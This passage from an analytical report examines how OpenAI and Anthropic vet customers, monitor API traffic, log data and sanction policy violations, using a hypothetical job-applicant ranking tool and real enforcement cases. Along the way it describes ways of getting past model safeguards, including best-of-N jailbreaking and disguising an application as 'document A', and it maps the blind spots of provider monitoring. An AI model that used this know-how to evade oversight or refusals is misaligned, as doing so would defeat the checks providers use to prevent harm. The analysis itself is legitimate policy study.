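Malware and stolen model capabilities explain most of the vetting so far, but OpenAI also reviews some uses because of their setting. Its October 2025 policy already forbade national security and intelligence uses without its review and approval. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists approval requirements for both national security and law enforcement, and Infobae (2026) reports that customers must get the approval beforehand. Police can harm people by acting on accurate, politely worded output that no filter would flag, so here OpenAI examines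 the customer's purpose. Its summary of the change does not cover what an agency must submit or whether anyone checks the use later.

### What a form could establish about the ranking tool

If OpenAI still used its old pre-launch form and the ranking firm filled it in honestly, the reviewer would learn straight away that the product scores job applicants and so falls under OpenAI's rule on human review.

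The video would show whether the recruiter sees the CV next to the score, and whether the screen has a button that rejects everyone below a chosen rank. A reviewer could make approval conditional on removing that button, or on making the recruiter open each application before rejecting it. OpenAI demanded changes at least as large from Rohrer. Such a condition would do more than a line in the usage policy to hinder an employer who wants to reject 350 people unread, because it would slow the employer down. The employer could still click through the files without reading them.

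The form could not show how employers would use the tool or whether it disadvantaged a group. Checking for disadvantage takes records of many real job applicants, as in the pymetrics data, and the application had served at most five people. The firm could also change the product after approval, which would leave the two-minute video out of date.

OpenAI's 2020 criteria might not have marked the tool as dangerous. The company considered open-ended applications, in which users can generate large amounts of text from any prompt, especially prone to misuse. It considered an application safer if it limited topic and length and kept a human in the loop. A recruiter who can only press "score" is about as constrained as a user can be. To recognize the danger, the reviewer would have had to give more weight to the separate question of how risky the application was, and to think about job applicants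 as well as users.

### Whether to vet more widely

A form that asks customers about their purpose depends on truthful answers. A company that sells hiring software, like the ranking firm, has little reason to lie, since OpenAI permits the use with human review and the company advertises the product anyway. The question would therefore be more reliable for many context-specific harms than for the deliberate misuse at which providers mostly aim their vetting, because someone writing malware will lie about it.

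OpenAI could start from the list in its October 2025 policy, which named 13 sensitive areas where customers may not automate high-stakes decisions without human review, including employment, housing, credit, insurance, education and medicine. OpenAI now requires approval for two of the 13, national security and law enforcement. Extending that requirement to the other 11 would cover the ranking tool but not most applications.

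Even so, the number of reviews could be large. In November 2021, OpenAI still reviewed every launch and had tens of thousands of developers. A forum user in *New Open AI App Review Process* recalled "long delays" before approval. A large software company can absorb a few weeks' wait more easily than a firm with two employees and one product. In the same discussion, though, another developer worried that under the faster system they could spend months on an application and learn after launch that it broke a rule. Approval in advance delays a small firm but also protects its investment, and when OpenAI ended the review, it shifted the risk of a late rejection onto developers.

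Vetting mistakes are also hard on small customers. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a developer describes submitting an ID and a selfie and apparently passing, but then finding the status "Identity rejected" with no way to try again. One forum post cannot show how often this happens, but OpenAI's rules leave such a person with few options. Its staff cannot override or explain a verification result, and for Daybreak it allows no retries or appeals. In 2026 OpenAI also removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of an error in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

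Vetting also reduces customers' privacy. Identity checks give another company passports and photographs, which it then has to protect. A review of purpose would also collect product plans, some from companies whose products compete with OpenAI's. The ranking firm might reasonably hesitate to send a demonstration of its next release to a supplier that could build the same feature into a chatbot.

Much of the pressure for stricter screening comes from efforts to stop distillation, and such screening may not help job applicants at all. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that in April 2026 a House committee unanimously passed a bill that would order action to identify, punish and deter distillation by foreign entities. Providers that respond by demanding more documents will learn more about who the ranking firm is but nothing more about what employers do with its scores.

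A less burdensome option would be to require registration for the 11 areas without a wait. OpenAI had such a rule for all applications for 15 days in 2022, after it ended compulsory waiting and before it ended registration. The ranking firm could prepare a short description and a recording in an afternoon. OpenAI would then have a list of hiring tools, could ask their makers how recruiters review the results, and could warn them when a new version of the model scored applicants differently. The answers would still come from the firm rather than from the employers, and a firm that bought through a cloud platform would not be on the list unless the platform also collected registrations.

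## What providers can see of a customer's application

Registration would give a provider a list of hiring tools, but a provider could also compile one from its own traffic. To score an applicant, the ranking firm has to send the model the job description and the CV. What the provider learns from that text depends on how much of the employer's process the firm includes, how long anyone keeps the text, and whose machines run the model.

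### From the request to the log

An API request can be very short. The example in OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, contains the model's name, a message labelled as coming from a user, and an optional code called a safety identifier, which stands for one of the deployer's own users. The ranking firm's requests are longer, and each one includes the firm's standing instructions, so the provider can identify the product from a single request. The provider also knows which account sent the request and when.

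Providers screen requests with classifiers before any person reads them. Classifiers are programs that sort text into categories such as "harmless" or "possible weapons research". OpenAI's classifiers assign a risk level to each request made to GPT-5 and later models. OpenAI's guide lists biology and chemistry as the areas in which the company currently restricts individual users for suspicious activity.

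Some attacks cannot be detected from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, where an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. A classifier that examined each request and then discarded it could not connect them, so providers keep logs.

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days. These may contain prompts, responses and classifier results, and OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. OpenAI's speech-to-text service leaves no abuse monitoring log, so a firm that used it to transcribe job interviews would create a log only when it sent the transcript to another model for scoring. Anthropic's standard retention period is also 30 days.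 If its classifiers flag a conversation as a violation, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven.

Anthropic requires logging for some models, and by default none of its employees can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Reviewers therefore mostly see the conversations that classifiers flag, and a classifier that looks for malware or weapons would not flag a request to score a warehouse manager's CV.

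### When the customer keeps the logs

When a provider approves a customer for zero data retention, it has little to look up later, but it still checks each request as it passes through. Anthropic still keeps its classifiers' results and, according to its *API and data retention*, may also keep the text of a flagged session. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for manual review, whatever the customer's settings. It can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for a particular model, after written notice, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

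In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering ordinary zero retention for its most capable models. It requires 30 days of log retention for these Covered Models, which were initially Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and now include Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Some customers received a temporary exception for their own internal applications.

OpenAI responded in August with a different plan, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the plan, called Private Safety Processing. The customer stores its prompts and answers on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's automated systems search them for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of an alert but do not see the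 text. A customer that disputes an alert can choose to show staff the relevant content.

Anthropic then announced a similar system, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The logs can stay in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys, while Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of them. Alerts go directly to the customer's staff. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and consulted every US bank that regulators consider systemically important worldwide.

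Providers may soon see even less. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test of Private Inference on 25 November. The feature isolates a customer's data while the model is running. It uses confidential computing, which processes data inside a protected part of the hardware and limits access through controls that outsiders can verify. Only a few companies can use it so far. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) reports that Private Safety Processing is also available to only a few companies, and that Anthropic's system has reached beta.

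These systems look for serious misuse. Anthropic lists attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and signs of stolen or leaked credentials. Alerting the customer works well for stolen credentials, because a bank wants to know that an intruder is using its account. It works less well when the customer profits from the violation. For example, if software could detect that an employer was rejecting applicants without reading their applications, the alert would go to the ranking firm, which is paid by that employer.

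### Analysing traffic in aggregate

A provider can also study its traffic without having staff read individual conversations. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to do this and described it in a December 2024 paper. A model extracts a few attributes from each conversation, such as the task the user wants done. Clio then groups similar descriptions and has a model write a title and summary for each group, leaving out personal details. It drops groups that come from too few accounts. Analysts see the remaining summaries arranged from broad topics to narrow ones.

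The researchers tested Clio on about 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. They also ran it on a million conversations from Anthropic's consumer chatbot and found that coding was the most common use, at more than 10%. Clio also helped Anthropic find and remove a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce search-engine spam, even though no single conversation broke the rules. Anthropic has since used aggregate data for economic research, and by July 2026 it had published six editions of its Economic Index, each based on millions of anonymised conversations.

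A tool like this could find a group of requests in business traffic that score job applicants, and show the group's size and whether it was growing. The provider could then copy the typical format of those requests, send the model identical CVs under different names, and compare the scores. If the model marked down one group of applicants, the provider could correct the model for every customer at once. This is probably the best use of aggregate analysis for hiring, because it needs no information about any particular employer. It could find a bias in the model itself, but not one that a deployer introduced through fine-tuning or an unusual prompt. It also would not show which employers read the applications.

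### How the access route changes the view

The provider sees most when people use its own chat product. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which summarises an investigation by 404 Media, OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to read excerpts from ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI first tries to remove names and addresses, but the contractors also see a summary of the user's past interactions. Their job is to improve the chatbot's answers, not to enforce the usage policy. Still, a recruiter who pastes CVs into a chatbot reveals more to the provider than one who uses the ranking tool, because the recruiter may then ask the chatbot to write rejections for everyone except the top five.

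When a customer buys a model through a cloud platform, the company that can see the traffic is not always the one that sends the bill. On Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company is the data processor, which handles the data on the customer's behalf. Anthropic is the processor for Claude Platform on AWS, Claude in Microsoft Foundry and a second version on Google Cloud. A firm can buy Fable 5.2 through AWS on either Bedrock or Claude Platform, but Anthropic holds the 30 days of logs only for Claude Platform.

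A customer may also run a model on a closed network with no connection back to the provider. A US court has considered one such situation, the use of Claude in classified systems.

| Route | What reaches the provider | What the provider can look up later |
|---|---|---|
| Its own chat product | The whole conversation, the user's account and often details of earlier chats | Stored conversations, some of which staff or contractors may read |
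| Direct API | Prompts, outputs and the customer's account details | Usually 30 days of logs, and flagged text for longer |
| API with zero data retention | The same text, but only during processing | Classifier results and, in some cases, flagged text |
| API with logs that the customer holds | The same text during processing, plus automated scans of the customer's logs | Limited safety signals at OpenAI; at Anthropic, alerts go to the customer |
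| Cloud platform that acts as data processor, such as Bedrock | Normally nothing | Normally nothing; the cloud company holds any logs |
| Provider's own service sold through a cloud, such as Claude Platform on AWS | The same as the direct API | The same as the direct API |
| Closed network | Nothing | Nothing |

### What the ranking tool's traffic leaves out

Suppose the ranking firm uses the direct API with ordinary logging, which is the best case for the provider. To judge whether an employer had complied with Anthropic's conditions on human review and disclosure, and with its separate ban on discrimination, the provider would need the following facts.

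| Fact | In the traffic? | Where a record might exist |
|---|---|---|
| The tool scores job applicants | Yes, in the standing instructions | The provider's logs |
| The score each applicant received | Yes | The provider's logs and the firm's database |
| Which employer is hiring | Sometimes, if the job description names it | The firm's customer records |
| The rank below which the employer rejects everyone | No | The employer's settings in the tool |
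| Who reviewed the ranking | No | The tool's activity log, if it has one |
| Whether the reviewer could change it | No | The tool's permissions and the employer's instructions to staff |
| Whether applicants were told about the AI | No | The application form or the rejection letter |
| Rejection rates by group | No | The employer's hiring decisions, combined with applicants' answers about race and sex |

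A better classifier would not supply the missing facts. Suppose 1,000 employers use the tool and 300 of them reject applicants without reading their applications. The requests look the same for all 1,000, and the classifier's only input is the requests. Even the best possible classifier could only assign each employer a 30% chance of breaking the rule, and that figure would have to come from somewhere other than the traffic.

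Whether Anthropic's rule applies depends on this hidden context, because the policy exempts internal summaries and analysis that are not the final recommendation. The ranking firm's request to condense a CV into five lines is probably exempt if the recruiter also reads the CV. The exemption is much harder to claim if the recruiter rejects people based on the summary alone, even though the request is worded the same.

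This could change as deployers hand more of the work to AI agents, models that carry out a series of actions using connected software. If the firm rebuilt its tool so that the model also sent the rejections, the provider might see 350 rejection emails written seconds after the last score and could reasonably infer that nobody had read the applications. But the firm could add an approval button to avoid that impression, and a recruiter could press it without reading anything, so an approval in the traffic would be weaker evidence of a review than it appears.

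### Safeguards that need nobody to look

Some safeguards work even if nobody at the provider reads the traffic. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and a model keeps that training wherever it runs, including on a closed network. Providers also run checks while the model is generating an answer. OpenAI uses both in GPT-5.6 and, according to its developer guide, may delay a response to a suspicious user until additional checks finish. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still apply to customers with the temporary exception from its logging rule.

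For malware this is a large advantage, since the provider can block a dangerous answer without storing it. For hiring, the safeguard can judge only what the prompt states. The model could refuse if the ranking firm told it to deduct 20 points from every applicant over the age of 50, or told it that software would reject everyone ranked below the top 50 without review. But the firm has no reason to mention the cut-off, because the model does not need it to score a CV. A dishonest firm could also write "a qualified recruiter reads every application", and the model would have no way to check.

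Anthropic or OpenAI could train its models to refuse to score job applicants. That would stop careless employers, but it would also block a use that the provider's policy allows. A firm could get around the refusal by calling an application "document A" and asking the model to compare it with a list of requirements.

### Getting the missing facts another way

Instead of relying on traffic, a provider could ask deployers to identify their users, require them to attest that they follow the rules, audit the largest of them, or invite reports from the public.

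Identifiers would help a provider tell apart the people and companies using a customer's application. Anthropic lets a customer create a profile for each end user, or for each company to which it resells access, and attach the profile's code to its requests. The customer can also send that person or company a link to a verification page. If the ranking firm created a profile for each employer, Anthropic could tell which employer's vacancies had produced which scores, and could raise a problem with one employer without disturbing the others. OpenAI's safety identifiers are less informative. OpenAI recommends but does not require them, and it advises developers to scramble email addresses and internal user IDs before using them as codes. OpenAI would then know that two requests came from the same user but not that the user recruits for a warehouse. Fuller identification has a commercial drawback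 for the firm, which would be giving its customer list to a possible competitor.

The advantage of attestations is that the provider would not need to see anything. Before closing a vacancy, the recruiter could be required to confirm that a named person had reviewed the rejected applications. Employers who had never read the usage policy would then learn what it requires. A false confirmation would be clear evidence of a breach, which a rejected applicant's lawyer might also use. A careless employer could still confirm a review that never took place. The ranking firm could make this harder by recording how long each application stayed open and reporting the totals, but it would then be monitoring recruiters at work, which raises privacy problems.

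Audits could supply nearly every fact in the table. An auditor can interview recruiters, test the software, and match scores to the employer's final decisions. A few audits could cover many people, since one vendor may screen applicants for many employers, as pymetrics did. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. A model provider could ask its largest hiring customers for the same kind of report without handling the underlying records.

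Audits are expensive, though, so a provider would probably limit them to large vendors and miss the small ranking firm. The provider would also have to add a right of inspection to its terms. Even a willing vendor may lack the necessary data, as pymetrics did for the many applicants who had not reported their race.

Reports from the public work best inside a provider's own product. OpenAI lets people report custom versions of ChatGPT, and the agents that businesses offer there, from within ChatGPT, so it knows immediately which product a report concerns. The applicant for the warehouse job has no such option. The recruiter is better placed to report, because her manager tells her to reject 350 people unread, which the traffic doesn't show. But she probably knows the ranking firm's name and not the model provider's, and she could lose her job by complaining. Providers could make reporting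 easier by requiring deployers to name the model when they disclose the use of AI. Some deployers would object to revealing their suppliers, though, and the provider would have to sort through many complaints about lawful rejections.

Monitoring has to respect confidentiality. Anthropic found that many customers in regulated industries want their own staff to review any alerts, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. A provider that insisted on looking more closely could lose these customers to one that didn't.

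Data protection law also limits what providers can see. In Europe, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and a processor acts on its instructions. In OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* (2024), a contract attached to its business terms, OpenAI took the role of processor and counted "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring" among the services it performed for the customer. Scanning for malware easily fits that description, but collecting applicants' race to check an employer's rejection rates fits it much less well. By collecting that data, OpenAI would arguably be pursuing its own purpose, and could become a controller with legal duties to every applicant. European law also gives data about race special protection. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows companies that make high-risk systems to use such data to detect bias, under strict conditions,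 but that exception would help the ranking firm and not the company that supplies its model.

Rules on where data may be stored further reduce what a provider can see. Customers who want OpenAI to store their API data in Europe must get approval for one of several arrangements that restrict OpenAI's ordinary abuse monitoring. As a result, OpenAI may see less of a European hiring tool, which the AI Act treats as high-risk, than of an American one.

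Better technology may ease part of this conflict. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, argues that safety does not require broad access to users' data and that encryption and confidential computing can support strong safeguards. That is plausible for misuse, where the evidence is already in the traffic and software can search it without showing it to anyone. In principle, the same methods could work for hiring, with software in the ranking firm's own systems calculating selection rates for each position and sending the provider only a pass or a fail. But someone would first have to add the employers' decisions and the applicants' race to those systems, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's usage policy requires this.

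## What happens when a violation is found

If a recruiter did complain, and a provider learned that an employer was rejecting 350 applicants without reading their applications, the provider would have to decide whether to warn someone, slow the service or cut it off, and whether to act against the employer or the ranking firm. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a range of sanctions, which they mostly use against content and behaviour that software can recognise.

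### From a warning to a closed account

If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the customer, slow down its requests, limit its access, suspend it or terminate it. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that warnings to API customers depend on how much violating behaviour the company sees across the customer's entire account. If 1,000 employers use the ranking tool through one account, one employer's violations may go unnoticed among the others' use, or may lead to a warning for the firm that serves them all.

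OpenAI describes its steps for GPT-5 in more detail. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model. When a deployer attaches a safety identifier to each of its users, OpenAI can block one user without affecting the others. It does so only when it is highly confident of a violation. OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". If it blocked a recruiter by mistake, the ranking firm could give her a new identifier, but OpenAI also asks deployers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

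OpenAI considers the law, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations when choosing a sanction, according to its *Transparency and content moderation*. Its help pages list harmful content, attempts to get past safeguards, spam, phishing and misuse of API keys as examples of what may lead to a warning. The examples don't include a recruiter's failure to review a ranking, but OpenAI can act on any breach of its usage policies.

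Providers generally choose whether to use these powers, but China is an exception. According to Klyman, its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to act against users' illegal activities, including by issuing warnings, limiting functions and suspending service. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House require companies to enforce their usage policies.

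### Acting on suspicion

On 12 November 2026, Anthropic lowered its threshold for acting against customers. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) compares the old and new wording. The September 2025 policy allowed Anthropic to act "if we learn that you have violated our Usage Policy". It can now act "if we suspect that you may have violated" it. Anthropic also added warnings and limits to its list of sanctions and clarified that a customer who triggers an automatic block has not necessarily broken a rule.

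Anthropic's commercial terms already allowed it to suspend a customer if it reasonably believed that the customer or one of its users was breaking the rules, so the change affects deployers less than it appears to. It does lower the threshold from reasonable belief to suspicion, and consumers and businesses now face the same wording.

The new wording could be useful for context-specific harm. Anthropic will rarely learn from its traffic whether a recruiter read the applications, but it might reasonably suspect that she had not if the ranking firm advertised a button that rejects everyone below a chosen rank. If Anthropic sent a warning, an innocent firm would have to do little more than reply and explain how its customers review the results. Suspending the firm on the same evidence would also punish its careful customers.

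### Appeals and mistakes

A customer who thinks a provider has made a mistake can appeal. OpenAI includes an appeal link in its notices and offers a form. Anthropic asks a banned user to log in with the banned account and fill in a form, and lets members of a suspended organisation request a review. Anthropic has warned that replies are taking longer than usual.

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans and the number of bans it overturns. The first counts appeared in its *Platform Security* (2025), and the company has updated them every six months.

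| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain the increase. More fraudulent accounts, more users and stricter detection could all have contributed. The higher success rate suggests that a larger share of the contested bans were mistakes, or that Anthropic had become more willing to correct its mistakes.

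Only 0.4% of all bans in early 2026 were overturned, but this is not an error rate, because about 96% of banned users did not appeal. Many of them probably ran networks of fake accounts and had no reason to appeal, while others may have given up or opened a new account. The totals also combine consumers with businesses, and usage policy breaches with accounts opened in unsupported countries, so they do not show how many deployers lost access or why.

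Appeals also reveal only mistaken account closures, because the companies that lose their accounts have every reason to complain. When a provider fails to act against a careless employer, job applicants suffer, but they have no account to appeal from and usually don't know there was a decision to contest.

On 18 April 2026, Mint reports, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, a Latin American company that offers international transfers and prepaid cards. Staff lost their conversation histories and their connections to other software. Anthropic's notice cited "a high volume of signals associated with your account which violate our Usage Policy" but did not identify the signals or the rule. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained on X that the only way to appeal was a Google Form. More than 15 hours after his post had spread widely, Anthropic restored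 the accounts and apologised. Molina said the suspension had apparently been a false positive.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* notes that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the appeal or the bad publicity got the accounts back. Other users commenting on the case said they had been submitting the same appeal form for months without success. These comments are weak evidence of how Anthropic treats appeals in general, since people whose appeals succeeded had less reason to comment.

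Belo lost tools its own staff used, but its customers could still send money. If the ranking firm lost its API account for 15 hours, its product would stop working for every employer at once.

Other providers have made similar mistakes. OpenAI has reported on its status page that a technical issue wrongly suspended some accounts, which it then restored. Google suspended users of its coding tool Antigravity. A reply to vrbarros in *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, a thread on Google's developer forum, announced an automated reversal for all affected accounts. The user who started the thread suspected that a browser extension for tracking usage limits had caused the suspension.

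### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if the violations it looks for are rare. In a hypothetical example, a provider has 100,000 deployers, and 200 of them break a particular rule. Its detector catches 90% of the violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

The detector flags 180 of the 200 violators. It also flags 1% of the 99,800 compliant deployers, which is 998. About 15% of the 1,178 flagged deployers have therefore broken the rule. If the provider suspended everyone the detector flagged, it would cut off more than five compliant deployers for each violator.

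The provider can suspend fewer innocent companies by adding human review. If reviewers cleared 95% of the innocent companies and confirmed 95% of the guilty ones, the provider would suspend 171 violators and about 50 innocent companies, so 77% of the suspensions would be right. But the reviewers would have to examine 1,178 companies, and 29 of the 200 violators would not be suspended. Alternatively, the provider could reduce the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, and 64% of the alarms would then be right without human review.

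This arithmetic is a good reason for providers that act on suspicion to match the sanction to the strength of the evidence. Nearly 1,000 unnecessary warnings would annoy customers, but the same number of unnecessary suspensions could put some small firms out of business.

Careless hiring may not be rare. If 30% of employers rejected applicants unread, the same detector would be right about 97% of the time. The provider has no such detector, though, because requests from careful and careless employers look alike. Better software and more reviewers can improve a provider's accuracy on malware, but for hiring it first needs evidence from outside the traffic.

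### Violations that outsiders found

An outside group found the best-known violation by a children's product. FoloToy, a company in Singapore, sold a $99 talking teddy bear called Kumma that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, bought AI toys and talked to them. It reported on 13 November 2025 that Kumma had discussed sexual fetishes in detail and asked about the user's own preferences, according to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*.

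The harm depended on the setting, since a conversation between adults about the same subjects might be harmless. But OpenAI could probably have recognised the setting, because a developer's standing instructions would normally tell the model that it is playing a teddy bear for children. OpenAI told PIRG that it monitors its service for violations and gives companies tools for detecting harmful content. Futurism's *Toys With Emotions* reports that FoloToy told PIRG it had built its own filters instead of using OpenAI's.

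OpenAI suspended FoloToy within a week of the report. It confirmed in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) that the suspension was for violating its policies. FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, said in CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* that the company had withdrawn its whole range of AI toys and begun a safety audit.

FoloToy resumed sales less than two weeks later, but whether OpenAI had restored its access is disputed. Landymore inferred in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that it had, because the website where customers choose a model for the toy offered two versions of GPT-5.1. OpenAI did not respond to a question about it. FoloToy's own website, however, credited the bear's conversation to Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

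In December NBC News tested five popular toys, including another FoloToy product, for *AI kids' toys talk about sex*. Wang told NBC that FoloToy now ran partly on GPT-5, while OpenAI said the company was still banned, according to the excerpts in *AI toys for kids* (2025). Both statements could be true if FoloToy reached the model through an intermediary or someone else's account. A year later OpenAI began requiring routers and gateways to get its approval, which is meant to make that kind of access easier to control.

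The packaging of one toy in the NBC tests, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, named ChatGPT. OpenAI said that Alilo was not a customer and that it had seen no API activity from Alilo's web domain, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Either the packaging was wrong or Alilo got the model from someone else. OpenAI promised to investigate, but it could not suspend an account until it knew which one, if any, supplied the toy.

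The suspension also had no effect on FoloToy's other suppliers. Landymore reports that Kumma gave its advice on finding knives, pills and matches when it ran on a model from the French company Mistral. FoloToy later wrote in *Building AI Toys for Families* that its toys do not depend on any single model provider. A deployer whose products are designed this way can lose one supplier and continue with another.

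PIRG tested the Kumma toy again after the audit and found it "better behaved". FoloToy attributes the improvement to stricter content rules and new safeguards, and its pause in sales seems to have mattered more than the loss of one model. PIRG's publicity, the threat to holiday sales and OpenAI's suspension all came within days of each other, so it is impossible to say which led the company to change.

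OpenAI acted even faster in an earlier case. In January 2024 the start-up Delphi built a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a Democratic candidate for US president, for a political group that supported him. OpenAI suspended Delphi's account a day after *The Washington Post* wrote about the bot. OpenAI's rules at the time prohibited political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent. The group had already asked Delphi to switch to openly available models, and the bot kept running without OpenAI's technology until Delphi took it down on the night of the suspension.

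A reporter could establish that violation by opening a web page, because the bot presented itself as a candidate's campaign tool, and PIRG needed only to buy a toy. Nobody can test the ranking tool that way, because an applicant sees neither the scores nor the recruiter's screen. A tester would have to submit matched applications, as Privacy International did, and even that would not prove that no person had read them.

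PIRG also had no account to lose when it tested the toys, but researchers who test a model directly can lose theirs. Longpre and colleagues, cited by Klyman, found that none of seven major developers with usage policies had a comprehensive exemption for researchers. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for one. Anthropic's current policy still forbids attempts to get past its safeguards without prior authorisation. Providers have reason to keep such a rule, since an attacker could claim to be a researcher, but it discourages some of the people most likely to find violations that monitoring misses.

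### When the provider sees the danger

OpenAI did find the danger itself in the Tumbler Ridge case, which involved its own chatbot rather than a deployer's product. In June 2025 it banned a ChatGPT account because of conversations about violence, but it did not tell the police. In February 2026 the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. OpenAI later found that the shooter had opened a second account after the ban. Sam Altman has since apologised publicly for not alerting police, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months.

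The provider had the whole conversation, and a reviewer could recognise the threat in the text. But a ban only stops the person from using the service. It doesn't change what they intend to do, and unless the provider also spots any new account, it can no longer see what they are planning. The only measure that might have addressed the danger was telling someone who could intervene.

Providers already do this for one kind of harm. Anthropic promises to report child sexual abuse material to the authorities, and in the first half of 2026 it sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files to the digital fingerprints of known images. Such a match is strong evidence, and US law requires companies to report such material when they become aware of it.

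Threats of violence are harder to judge. Many people write about violence in fiction, in anger or out of curiosity, and very few go on to attack anyone. The base-rate problem therefore applies to police reports too, and a false alarm could bring armed officers to an innocent person's door. That risk is a good reason to require strong evidence before a report, but a weaker reason for only closing the account of someone the company already considers dangerous.

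In hiring, the equivalent of a police report would be a message to the employer's head office, the applicants or a regulator. Anthropic does not promise any of these in its usage policy. The ranking firm might well object if Anthropic sent one, because the firm would lose a customer. But if Anthropic only closed the firm's account, the employer could buy another ranking tool and continue to reject applicants without reading their applications.

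### How many customers comply

Ban counts leave out violations the provider missed, so researchers have to test products themselves to find out how many customers follow the rules.

The largest test of this kind covers custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people configure for a purpose and share through OpenAI's store. In 2025 David Rodriguez and colleagues tested 782 of them in three categories: romantic companions, cybersecurity and academic help. Their software found the GPTs, wrote prompts designed to get each one to break a particular OpenAI rule, and had a language model judge the answers. The model's judgments agreed closely with a set that people had labelled by hand. Of the GPTs tested, 58.7% showed signs of breaking the rules, and popular ones did no better than others.

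The researchers chose categories in which violations seemed likely and used prompts designed to provoke them. That rate therefore measures what a GPT can be led to do, and does not apply to the whole store, let alone to all deployers. They also found that most of the problems came from the underlying OpenAI models, not from creators' customisations. Suspending a GPT's creator would do little about a fault in the model, and it is also hard to see what creators could have done to comply except write better instructions.

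New York City's bias-audit law, which also requires employers to notify applicants, is a closer parallel to the ranking tool. In a 2024 investigation by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it leaves employers a lot of room to decide whether their tools are covered. An employer that lets a person make the final choice may conclude that its tool isn't covered.

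The usage policies of Anthropic and OpenAI share a weakness with New York's audit rule, because the company using the AI first decides whether its use is covered. New York at least requires a public audit, which outsiders can look for, as 155 students did. The providers' rule on human review requires no public document, so outsiders can't check compliance that way.

Providers reveal little that would fill this gap. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly assessment by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on what they disclose. Klyman, citing the 2023 edition, wrote that few developers explained how they enforced their policies. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may be because of added indicators and companies. In the 2025 edition, the researchers listed the use and impact of models after release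 among the subjects on which companies were most secretive.

Anthropic publishes a count of bans, which is more than many companies do, but the count does not show whether Anthropic has ever sanctioned a company for skipping human review. A useful disclosure would separate business customers from consumers, group sanctions by rule, and report how many cases began with an outside complaint. These figures would not identify customers or help anyone evade detection.

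### Whether unenforced rules deter

Klyman argues, without testing the claim, that usage restrictions can dissuade people even if nobody enforces them, because most companies and users are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy. This is plausible. A large employer's lawyers may read the policy before the company buys anything, and a software firm may add a review screen because its customers ask whether the product complies. Most of the available evidence is ambiguous.

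Known violations do not show how often usage policies deter companies. The policies failed to deter FoloToy, which used OpenAI's models in a toy despite strict rules on protecting minors, and the developer of the Phillips bot, which OpenAI said had knowingly broken its policy. But companies that read the rules and dropped an idea do not appear in the news, so a list of violators would look much the same whether the rules deterred many others or none.

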